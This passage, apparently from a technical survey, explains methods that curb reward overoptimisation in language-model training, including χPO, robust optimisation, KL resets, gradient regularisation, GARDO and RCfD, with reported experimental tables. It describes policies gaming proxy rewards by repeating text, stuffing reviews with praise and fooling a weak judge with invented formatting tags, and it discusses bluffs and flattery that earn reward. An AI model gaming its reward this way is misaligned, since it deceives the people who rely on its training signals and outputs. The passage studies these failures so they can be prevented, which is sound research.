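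In a small example from the paper, the reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, each of two rare answers once in 2n times, where n is the number of pairs in the data, and a harmless filler the rest of the time. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the training code does not specify which. With n = 1,000, there is about a one in seven chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learned reward may then favour the wrong one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.072 would give the wrong answer about half the time, while χPO would give it about 0.8 per cent of the time, even with a smaller β of 0.032.

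The guarantee has demanding assumptions. Both answers in each pair must come from the reference policy, the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the model being trained must be able to represent the ideal policy. The guarantee also treats the reward underlying the labels as the true reward, so it doesn't cover a bias that all labellers share. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 when R is 5, so the formula is more useful for showing how the error shrinks with more data than for predicting its size. There is also no known way to choose the ideal β from the data.

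Huang and colleagues compared the methods by training Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the results:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO performed too similarly to distinguish in DPO's standard setup of one pass at β = 0.05. χPO degraded much less than DPO under weak penalties and repeated training, though it too got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. Comparing them at equal β somewhat favours χPO, because χPO adds a χ² penalty to DPO's KL penalty. As in the language-model test by Laidlaw and colleagues, the benefit was mostly greater tolerance of poor settings, with little improvement at the best ones.

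### Preparing for the worst true reward

Many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They fix the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy, which doesn't affect the choice of policy, and solve for the least favourable reward exactly. Writing g for the proxy gain divided by σ_proxy, the worst-case gain is

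worst true gain / σ_true = r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The argument reverses the earlier proof by splitting the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Subtracting g² removes the share of the χ² divergence that the policy used to raise the proxy reward, since that share cannot also lower the remainder.

In the three-answer prompt, the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a gain of 0.28 for the policy at λ = 0.3, while the new formula gives 0.39, the actual gain. The formula matches the actual gain because this policy changes each probability in proportion to how far the proxy reward is from its average, which doesn't change the average of anything uncorrelated with the proxy.

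The worst-case method is also more cautious about poor proxies. With both rewards standardised, ORPO's coefficient is √(1 − r²), which never exceeds 1. The worst-case method uses √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 3.2 at a correlation of r = 0.3. For behaviour the reference policy never shows, the correlation gives no information, and the worst possible reward has no lower limit. The method therefore depends on a broad reference policy, as ORPO does.

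A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time in traffic. This rules out many implausible worst cases. The weights in the worst case that remains show which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

Liu and colleagues report that both versions had better worst-case rewards than ORPO across five environments. This is partly expected, since both were trained for worst-case reward. They also report higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence that the extra caution is useful. But the developer still has to choose r, and the method needs accurate estimates of the occupancy measures.

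## Replacing the fixed anchor

The KL and χ² penalties measure distance from a frozen reference policy, so they discourage useful changes as well as harmful ones. In 2025 several developers reported training reasoning models without these penalties, mainly on tasks where a program can check the answer. Others kept the KL penalty but updated the reference policy during training, and a 2026 method penalises something other than distance.

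### Training without a KL penalty

Most of these developers use variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI left out the KL penalty when it trained its open model on mathematics, code and science, but gives no reason. It also does not specify whether a penalty applied in a later stage, which used a reward model trained on human preferences.

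The Allen Institute for AI dropped the penalty for a wider range of tasks in *Olmo 3* (2025). Programs checked the answers in mathematics, coding and instruction following. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts were general chat, however, and a language model scored those answers between 0 and 1. The team explains that removing the penalty is common practice and allows larger updates, and reports that it caused neither overoptimisation nor instability. The smaller model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat test judged by another language model, rose from 50.6 to 52.1 during this stage, so its chat ability at least did not collapse. Xiaomi gives similar reasons for removing the penalty in *MiMo* (2025).

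*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek-R1, describes two direct comparisons of training with and without the KL penalty. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty kept answers from growing longer. In the Skywork-OR1 project, the penalty pulled the KL divergence towards zero, and scores on a mathematics competition levelled off. Two other teams kept the penalty and still reported large gains.

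A reliable checker removes much of the need for a KL penalty because no wrong answer can outscore a right one. The penalty can also outweigh the reward on hard problems. Suppose that correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and together have a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. A policy that always solves the problem has a KL divergence of about 13.8, so at β = 0.1 its penalty is 1.38, and it scores lower than a policy that never learned to solve the problem.

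*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) offers an apparent counterexample. GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task, but that penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the training data. It stabilized repeated updates on the same data and did not tie the policy to its starting point.

### Resetting the reference policy

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA kept a very small penalty (β = 0.0001) during the long training of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The team argues that dropping the penalty mostly suits models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own model could already write coherent reasoning. That argument doesn't explain the other results very well, because the Skywork-OR1 comparison started from a larger model in the same family and Olmo 3 had been through both SFT and DPO.

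NVIDIA addressed the growing penalty with reference resets, which replace the reference policy with a copy of the current policy. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, so training can continue. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that without resets, the penalty comes to dominate the objective after a few hundred steps and stalls training.

The NVIDIA team reset both the reference policy and the optimiser's state when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The first run became unstable near its end, but scores improved again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. Later stages also added new data, more answers per prompt and a penalty for answers that failed to end properly, so the overall gains are weak evidence that resets help on their own.

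Resets give up the limit on total drift. If each round of training reaches its exact optimum, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(k · r(y)/β)

This is also the optimum of a single round with the coefficient β/k. In the three-answer prompt, four rounds at β = 2 therefore end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.5:

| Round | Equivalent β | KL from the current reference | KL from the original reference | True reward |
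|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.511 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 2.44 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 5.60 | −0.746 |

A developer who watched only the distance from the current reference policy would never see a divergence above 0.46.

Real training doesn't reach these optima exactly, and resets have done better in experiments than the formula suggests. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested them in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplying the labels and judging the results, and usually reset the reference policy every 200 steps. The table gives win rates against the dataset's own summaries:

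| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

The formula predicts that resets at β = 0.3 should eventually match a fixed reference at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps the two proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The optimum alone can't explain this difference, so Ackermann and colleagues looked at how training reaches the optimum.

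### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

The gradient of the average proxy reward describes how quickly that reward changes as each of the policy's parameters changes. Its norm, or length, measures the overall steepness. After each reset, the norm rose sharply while the reward climbed, then fell once the reward levelled off. Sharpness, measured as the largest drop in proxy reward after any of 32 small random changes to the parameters, fell with it. So did the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current answers, computed with labels from the gold model.

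Ackermann and colleagues propose that reward hacking often means climbing a narrow peak in the proxy reward, and that long rounds between resets help the policy settle somewhere flatter. Their argument has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient's norm steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly alter the average reward.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy seldom produces two very similar answers with very different proxy rewards.
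3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, any such pair reveals an error in the proxy.

The last step gives a lower bound on the reward model's error. Suppose the true rewards of two answers within a distance δ of each other can differ by at most Lδ, and let P be the probability that two of the policy's answers are this close but have proxy rewards more than K apart. When K is greater than Lδ,

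excess Bradley–Terry loss ≥ 2 · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P

The excess loss is the reward model's loss minus the loss the true reward would have. With Lδ = 0.5 and K = 4, each such pair adds at least 0.26 to the excess loss on average. If these pairs make up a tenth of all pairs, the excess loss is at least 0.026. Making them rarer lowers this minimum but doesn't remove other kinds of error.

The proof treats an answer as a point in a continuous space, with the policy's answers normally distributed around a mean. Language models choose discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using distance in meaning, but concede that the assumption of gradual change may fail in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. The case for using the method on language models therefore rests mostly on experiments.

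### Penalising the gradient

Ideally, training would maximise the proxy reward while keeping the reward model accurate on the policy's current answers. Measuring that accuracy takes fresh labels, so the method, called gradient regularisation, penalises steepness instead:

maximise: J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective has no reference policy.

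Calculating the exact gradient of the penalty would involve second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. A finite-difference estimate avoids them. Training code normally minimises a loss, which here is roughly −J, and each update works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss, g₁, from a batch of scored answers.
2. Move the parameters temporarily by ε · g₁, which makes the loss slightly worse.
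3. Calculate the gradient again at this point, g₂, using the same answers.
4. Restore the parameters and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

If the gradient changes a lot over this short step, the surface is sharply curved and the correction is large. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂, and training used only the gradient from the slightly worse point.

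The second gradient raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra time was small. Generating new answers for the second gradient would have nearly doubled the running time. Doing so also gave worse results at three of the four penalty strengths tested, though each was tested with only one random seed.

The three-answer prompt shows how the penalty can help and how it can fail. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer, no longer gives the weak answer, and gives the exploit with probability p. The average proxy reward is then 1 + 4p, and the squared norm of its gradient is 32p²(1 − p)². This squared norm is zero when the policy always gives the good answer and rises to 2 when the two answers are equally likely. At γ = 1, a policy that rarely gives the exploit at first stops changing when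 p reaches about 0.08, where the true reward is 0.84.

But the squared norm is also zero when the policy always gives the exploit, so the penalty makes the exploit harder to reach without making it score any lower. A policy that starts with p above about 0.37 ends up always giving the exploit, and if γ is below about 0.65, every policy does. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour regions where the reward is flat but wrong, and that a low gradient norm would then be falsely reassuring, though they did not see this happen. It might happen with a reward model that consistently overvalues longer answers, because its error need not form a narrow peak.

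### Results against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues compared gradient regularisation with a KL penalty on chat prompts and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using Qwen2.5 models. Chat scores are win rates against the dataset's answers, and GSM8K scores are accuracies:

| Task and reward | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
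| Chat, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

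The chat result depended on the reward model. When the team repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with two more reward models, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, but resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation with the most accurate reward model (42.4 per cent against 40.2). GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the finished policies, so the comparison can't detect bias in that model's preferences.

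The advantage is less clear for summarisation. The main comparison tested resets, not explicit gradient regularisation. In a separate single-seed test on Pythia 1B, gradient regularisation scored 58.4 per cent at its best setting, compared with 62.2 per cent for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1 per cent for resets. The runs may have differed in length, but this result gives no reason to prefer gradient regularisation to resets on that task.

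With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty did no better than training without one, and did clearly worse for the smaller model. This supports the developers who dropped the penalty. However, the policy could still optimise the wrong part of the reward. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and correct formatting up to 3, and without a penalty the smaller policy concentrated on formatting at the expense of accuracy. Gradient regularisation gave slightly worse formatting but more correct answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the unpenalised policy's accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent between steps 250 and 1,000, while with gradient regularisation it rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent.

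The judge experiment shows that dropping the penalty is risky when the checker is weak. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, was given the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Policies trained without the penalty learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and one ended far below its starting accuracy. The gradient's norm rose as the exploitation began, so it could serve as a warning. Olmo 3's developers also used a language-model judge without a KL penalty, but theirs had 32 billion parameters and was presumably harder to exploit.

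The KL penalty may have been at a disadvantage in the GSM8K tests because the team used β = 0.05 without tuning it for these tasks. NVIDIA's coefficient was 500 times smaller, although differences in reward scale make the two hard to compare directly. The team did not tune γ for gradient regularisation either, but the value they used happened to suit the tasks.

### Penalising only suspect samples

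*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty to only about 10 per cent of samples when training image generators. Its two proxy rewards measure whether an image contains the requested text and whether it shows the requested objects in the right arrangement. Both rewards can rise while the image becomes noisy or blurred.

To find suspect images, they compare each image's rank under the proxy with its rank under two other reward models:

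uncertainty = proxy win rate − average win rate under the other two models

An image's win rate is the share of other images in the batch that it beats. An image that beats 95 per cent of the batch on the proxy but only 30 and 20 per cent on the other models has an uncertainty of 0.70. The penalty applies only to the images with the highest uncertainty. The training code also resets the reference policy when the KL divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. A third component gives more credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

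The table compares the methods after 600 steps on the text task and 2,000 on the object task. HPSv3, a separate model of human preferences, measures image quality and played no part in the training:

| Method | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every sample | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
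| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Without the diversity component, GARDO came close to or exceeded the proxy reward of unpenalised training and avoided over half of the drop in HPSv3. Penalising every sample still gave the best image quality, but with a lower proxy reward. So a small share of the samples seems to account for much of the drop in quality, but not all of it. The ablation didn't test selection and resets separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

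In the three-answer prompt, selection works very well if it picks out the exploit. With β = 1.3 and a penalty on the exploit alone, the best policy gives the exploit 0.8 per cent of the time and the good answer otherwise. Its true reward is 0.98, compared with 0.54 when the same penalty applies to every answer. But if selection misses the exploit, nothing stops the policy from always giving it.

Resets can also undo this protection. Each reset makes the best policy about eight times more likely to give the exploit, so the exploit's probability would rise from 0.8 per cent to 6.4, then 51, then 100. In GARDO's text task, training for 1,400 steps instead of 600 raised the proxy reward to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51, which may be a mild version of this effect.

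He and colleagues name the dependence on extra reward models as their main limitation. Those models helped here because they scored appearance and human preference, which the text and object checks did not measure. For a chatbot, a second reward model trained on the same preference pairs might share the proxy's errors, a weakness that also limits reward-model ensembles.

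## Aiming for the score of a human demonstration

The remedies so far either maximize the proxy reward under some restraint or stop at a target that the developer finds by repeated evaluation. A human demonstration can supply the target instead. If a person has written a good answer to a prompt, the reward model's score for it shows roughly how high a good answer should score. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2024) introduces Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), which trains the policy to match this score rather than exceed it.

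### Rewarding closeness

Let y be the policy's answer to a prompt x, and y_d the demonstration. The same reward model, r, scores both, and the policy earns

R(x, y) = −(r(x, y) − r(x, y_d))²

An answer gets the highest possible reward, 0, when it scores exactly as high as the demonstration. Scoring 2 points too high lowers the reward as much as scoring 2 points too low. PPO maximises R as usual. The RCfD runs used no KL penalty.

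The idea comes from robotics, where demonstrations help stop a policy from learning movements that only work in a simulator. Rita and colleagues cite two examples from 2018. Peng and colleagues added a reward term that kept motion close to a demonstration, and Zhu and colleagues added a reward from a network that detected movements that did not match a demonstration. RCfD also uses demonstrations to keep behaviour realistic, but it compares only scores, so the policy's answer does not have to share any wording with the demonstration.

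In the three-answer prompt, with the good answer as the demonstration, the target is 1:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | RCfD reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploit | −1 | 5 | −16 |

The exploit goes from the best answer to by far the worst. If we add a KL penalty, no value of β is too small. The best policy's true reward is 0.52 at β = 2 and 0.83 at β = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as β falls to zero.

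RCfD also avoids two weaknesses of a target for the average reward. One is that a policy can reach such a target by mixing bad answers. Giving the exploit 20 per cent of the time and the weak answer otherwise produces an average proxy reward of exactly 1, but an average RCfD reward of −4. This is because

average RCfD reward = −(average score − target)² − variance of the scores

so the policy has to come close to the target with every answer. The other weakness is that preference labels leave the zero point of each prompt's scores open. RCfD subtracts one score from another for the same prompt, so the zero point cancels out. The scale of the scores still matters if there is a KL penalty.

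Under RCfD, a demonstration always earns the maximum reward, even when the reward model ranks it wrongly. Suppose a bias shared by all labellers gives the weak answer a score of 1.5. A policy that maximises the score would then prefer the weak answer to the good one. Under RCfD, the weak answer earns −0.25, while the good answer, which is the demonstration, still earns 0.

### Different answers with the same score

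A fourth answer, a confident bluff, might have a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 1. Its RCfD reward would be 0, the same as the good answer's. With a KL penalty, the trained policy would give the two answers in the same proportions as the reference policy. Without the penalty, either answer would be optimal. Maximising the proxy reward wouldn't separate them either, but under RCfD no answer can earn a higher reward than the bluff.

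The first experiment by Rita and colleagues shows that texts with equal scores can differ greatly in quality. They trained Llama 2 7B to continue Wikipedia articles from their first 64 tokens, using the real continuation of up to 320 tokens as the demonstration. The reward was the average log-probability per token under a frozen copy of the model, so it measured how predictable the text was.

They chose this reward because of a known weakness of imitation. A language model learns to predict each token from text that people wrote, but when it writes, it must continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of training methods, cites a bound on the loss from such imitation that grows with the square of the task's length. In the Wikipedia experiment, the untrained model's text became less probable as it got longer, while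 human text did not. Supervised fine-tuning on the articles barely reduced the problem.

Llama's 70-billion-parameter chat model judged whether a person had written each text. The log-probabilities are for texts of up to 700 tokens:

| Text | Log-probability per token | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | −1.95 | 0.73 |
| Untrained model | −2.28 | 0.20 |
| Trained to maximise log-probability | −0.19 | 0.01 |
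| RCfD | −1.94 | 0.33 |
| Untrained model, temperature 0.96 | −1.96 | 0.33 |

A log-probability of −1.95 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 14 per cent, and −0.19 to about 83 per cent. The policy that maximised the reward reached −0.19 by repeating itself. When asked to continue an article about a stone house in Illinois, it wrote the opening sentences again and again. RCfD avoided this repetition and matched the human average almost exactly, even in texts much longer than those it was trained on.

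Yet the judge found RCfD's texts natural less than half as often as the human ones. The RCfD continuation of the same article mentions amateur fencing championships held in the house, which seems to be made up. A plausible made-up detail can be as predictable as a fact, so the score does not discourage it.

The last row of the table also weakens the case for RCfD on this task. Temperature is a setting that makes likely tokens more likely when it is below 1. Lowering it slightly gave the same naturalness as RCfD, without any training. Rita and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, but argue that RCfD has the advantage of relying only on demonstrations, without assumptions about the sampling distribution or tuning for a particular model.

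### Film reviews

The second experiment used a reward that nobody can match by adjusting the temperature. Llama 2 7B received the first ten tokens of a positive film review and wrote the rest, up to 160 tokens. A small classifier, DistilBERT, scored how positive the review was, and the rest of the original review served as the demonstration. The same judge model decided whether each result was positive (success) and whether a person could have written it (naturalness).

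| Method | Average proxy reward | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Before training | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SFT | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| No penalty | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

This is the clearest case of overoptimisation in the paper. Without a penalty, the policy wrote long strings of praise in which nearly every other word was "beautifully", "superbly" or "brilliant". RCfD made the reviews more positive without making them any less natural, and it made better use of the demonstrations than SFT did.

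A well-chosen KL penalty did slightly better than RCfD on both measures, but the judge is too crude to show whether such small differences are real. Rita and colleagues say that the judge's scores depend heavily on how they word the question and are mainly useful for detecting extreme failures. When they first had the judge rate human texts, without showing it an example, it gave them very low scores.

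The stronger argument for RCfD is that it came close to the demonstrations' average reward without a search for β. Moving β from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the policy noticeably, and a developer can't predict the effect before training. The team still tuned learning rates, batch sizes and other settings for every method, including RCfD.

### Reddit summaries

The third experiment is closest to ordinary RLHF. The policy, Alpaca-7B, summarised Reddit posts, and the reward model was an OpenAssistant model trained on several sets of human preferences, including comparisons of Reddit summaries. The team kept only the comparisons that labellers were confident about. This left 22,000 posts, each with its preferred summary as the demonstration.

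The judge model rated each summary's success, factual accuracy, naturalness and verbosity. The last two rows come from runs with an additional reward for brevity:

| Method | Proxy reward | Tokens | Success | Factuality | Naturalness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40.2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Before training | 0.45 | 115 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
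| SFT | 0.03 | 43.8 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| SFT, then DPO | 3.84 | 128 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| No penalty | 5.64 | 95.2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.12 | 3.92 | 136 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum with length | 4.68 | 50.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| RCfD with length | 4.23 | 39.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

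Maximising the reward without a penalty did not degrade the summaries. The resulting policy's proxy reward was well above that of the demonstrations, yet its summaries were shorter than RCfD's and at least as good on every measure. Rita and colleagues suggest that the reward model was good enough. Since no overoptimisation occurred, this experiment can't show that RCfD prevents it.

Matching one score again did not control the output's other properties. RCfD matched the demonstrations' average reward but wrote 138 tokens per summary, more than three times as many as people wrote. The team therefore added a second reward equal to minus the number of tokens. In the weighted sum, each token lowered the total by 0.005 points. The team chose this weight by training with several values and keeping the one that best matched the demonstrations.

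RCfD doesn't need such a weight. It compares each of the two scores with the demonstration's score, rescales the two results to a common mean and spread, and adds them. An answer that matches the demonstration on both scores already gets the highest reward, so the relative weight matters only when the policy can't reach both targets. RCfD's summaries shrank to 39.4 tokens, against 40.2 for the demonstrations, and kept their high ratings. DPO's summaries moved away from the human length, growing from 44 tokens to 128 over 4,000 training steps.

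A policy's scores can be close to those of the demonstrations on average but differ in spread. Rita and colleagues also measured the distance between the two distributions of scores. It was 0.04 when RCfD used only the preference score but 0.39, averaged over both scores, when it also used length. One possible reason is that the policy never sees the demonstration. If people write 20 tokens for one post and 60 for a very similar one, the squared penalty is smallest when the policy writes 40 for both.

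### A score to match is also a ceiling

A policy trained with RCfD loses reward if its answer scores higher than the demonstration. If the three-answer prompt also had an excellent answer, with true and proxy rewards both equal to 2, RCfD would give it −1, the same as the weak answer.

In two of the three experiments, the demonstrations' score was probably too low a target. The best film-review policy averaged half a point more reward than the demonstrations and the unpenalised summarisation policy averaged 1.5 points more, yet neither showed visible harm. A demonstration's score is therefore a cautious guess at where the reward stops being useful. It is a less attractive target when the policy can already write better answers than the people who supply the demonstrations.

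The ceiling applies only to what the reward model measures. RCfD's summaries received higher ratings than the human ones for success, factuality and naturalness, though their proxy reward was almost the same. The policy can improve in these ways, but the reward does not train it to.

Two alternatives let a policy exceed the reference point. The first treats every score above a threshold as equally good. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this while the model generates answers, without training the model. In its example, over 90 per cent of answers with a harmlessness score of at least −12 were judged harmless, so raising the score further seemed unnecessary. The second alternative is the bounded reward that Fu and colleagues tested, σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability of preferring the policy's answer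 to the reference answer. Once the policy's score passes the reference score, the reward keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

With the good answer as the reference in both cases, the rewards are:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | RCfD | Capped at the reference score | σ(r − r_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Bluff | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
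| Excellent | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Exploit | −1 | 5 | −16 | 1 | 0.98 |

The cap rewards the exploit as much as the good answer, and the sigmoid still ranks it first, so both need something else to keep the exploit rare. Only RCfD ranks the exploit last, but it also discourages the excellent answer. None of these rules can do better, because they depend only on the score, not on whether the answer deserves it.

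The sigmoid method also takes less human work, because Fu and colleagues get their reference answers from the SFT model and nobody has to write a demonstration for each prompt at this stage. They use ten reference answers per prompt by default, but one is enough for good performance. Unlike in most experiments of this kind, people also checked the results. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons and preferred the trained policy's answer in 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of them, close to the judge model's 68.5 per cent.

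### The supply and quality of demonstrations

RCfD can train only on prompts that have a demonstration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the prompts. To obtain demonstrations, Rita and colleagues suggest filtering existing text for good examples, asking annotators to mark high-quality answers, or sampling from a stronger model.

They also propose, but did not test, a model that predicts the demonstration's score from the prompt. In principle, this would lose very little. The policy doesn't see the demonstration, so it can at best aim for the average score of demonstrations on that prompt, which an accurate predictor would supply. The average RCfD reward would then change only by a constant. An inaccurate predictor would set some targets too high, leaving room for exploits, and others too low.

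Rewards that are either 0 or 1 cause a problem for the same reason. If 60 per cent of the demonstrations for some kind of prompt score 0, the policy does best by scoring 0 every time. The demonstrations therefore have to be good according to the reward model, not just according to people. An excellent demonstration in an unusual style may get a low score, and the policy would then learn to write answers that get the same low score and may deserve it.

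RCfD also inherits bias from the demonstrations. Rita and colleagues expect it to copy less of the demonstrators' style than SFT does, because it trains the policy only on the demonstrations' scores. But if the demonstrators flatter the reader and the reward model gives higher scores to flattery, the target score includes points for flattery, and the policy can earn them by flattering too. Rita and colleagues add that the method relies more heavily on the fairness of the reward model and the quality of the initial policy.

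### Learning the reward from demonstrations

Little later work seems to test or extend RCfD. Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly used demonstrations to learn or correct the reward instead. The general approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice. In the version described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, training alternates between a reward model, which learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers, and the policy, which learns to produce answers that score like demonstrations.

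*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) gives the closest recent comparison of matching with maximising. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers, including a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the answer's length and its mix of topics. A simple classifier, D, learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers using these numbers, their squares and their products. The policy's reward is log D, the logarithm of the estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. The squared terms let the classifier favour a middling value. If demonstrations usually have a helpfulness score of 8 out of 10, an answer that scores 10 can get a lower reward than one that scores 8.

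They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer adults and children differently, using 4,000 demonstrations. GPT-5.1 wrote these, so despite the paper's title the policy was imitating another model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each policy's answers with those of the original model:

| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
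| Maximising helpfulness and harmlessness | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

After SFT, maximising the two scores made the policy worse, while learning to resemble the demonstrations improved it. This supports the idea behind RCfD, but PARED also used length and topics, which the maximising policy's reward left out, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information. Matching the demonstrations gave no advantage when training started from the original model. With a different model, Gemma 3 4B, PARED after SFT won 61.8 per cent of comparisons, against 50.1 per cent for SFT alone.

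PARED eases the shortage of demonstrations because its classifier, once trained on them, can score answers to prompts that have none. In a test on new prompts, Wiliński and colleagues used the classifier to choose the best of 16 answers from another model, and the chosen answer beat a random one in 58.2 per cent of comparisons.

This method still limits how good the policy can become. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* points out that a policy can depart from the demonstrations in ways that fit the intent behind them. But if its answers became recognisably better than the demonstrations, the classifier could distinguish the two and would give the policy's answers lower scores.

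*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that policies can overoptimise a learned reward too. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such rewards can train a model to reason better, but warns that the reward sometimes rises with no lasting gain in accuracy on held-out problems. This happened more often when the reward model gave more detailed feedback within each answer. Updating the reward model as the policy changes is meant to counter this, whereas RCfD leaves the reward model unchanged.

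In robotics, a few demonstrations can correct an existing reward model before training begins. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses them to rewrite the task instruction given to a frozen vision-language model, which then scores the robot's behaviour. Without this correction, the model led to severe reward hacking. The method needs far fewer demonstrations than RCfD, but the rewritten instruction may fit those demonstrations too closely and fail when the visual conditions change.

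## Adding imitation to preference training

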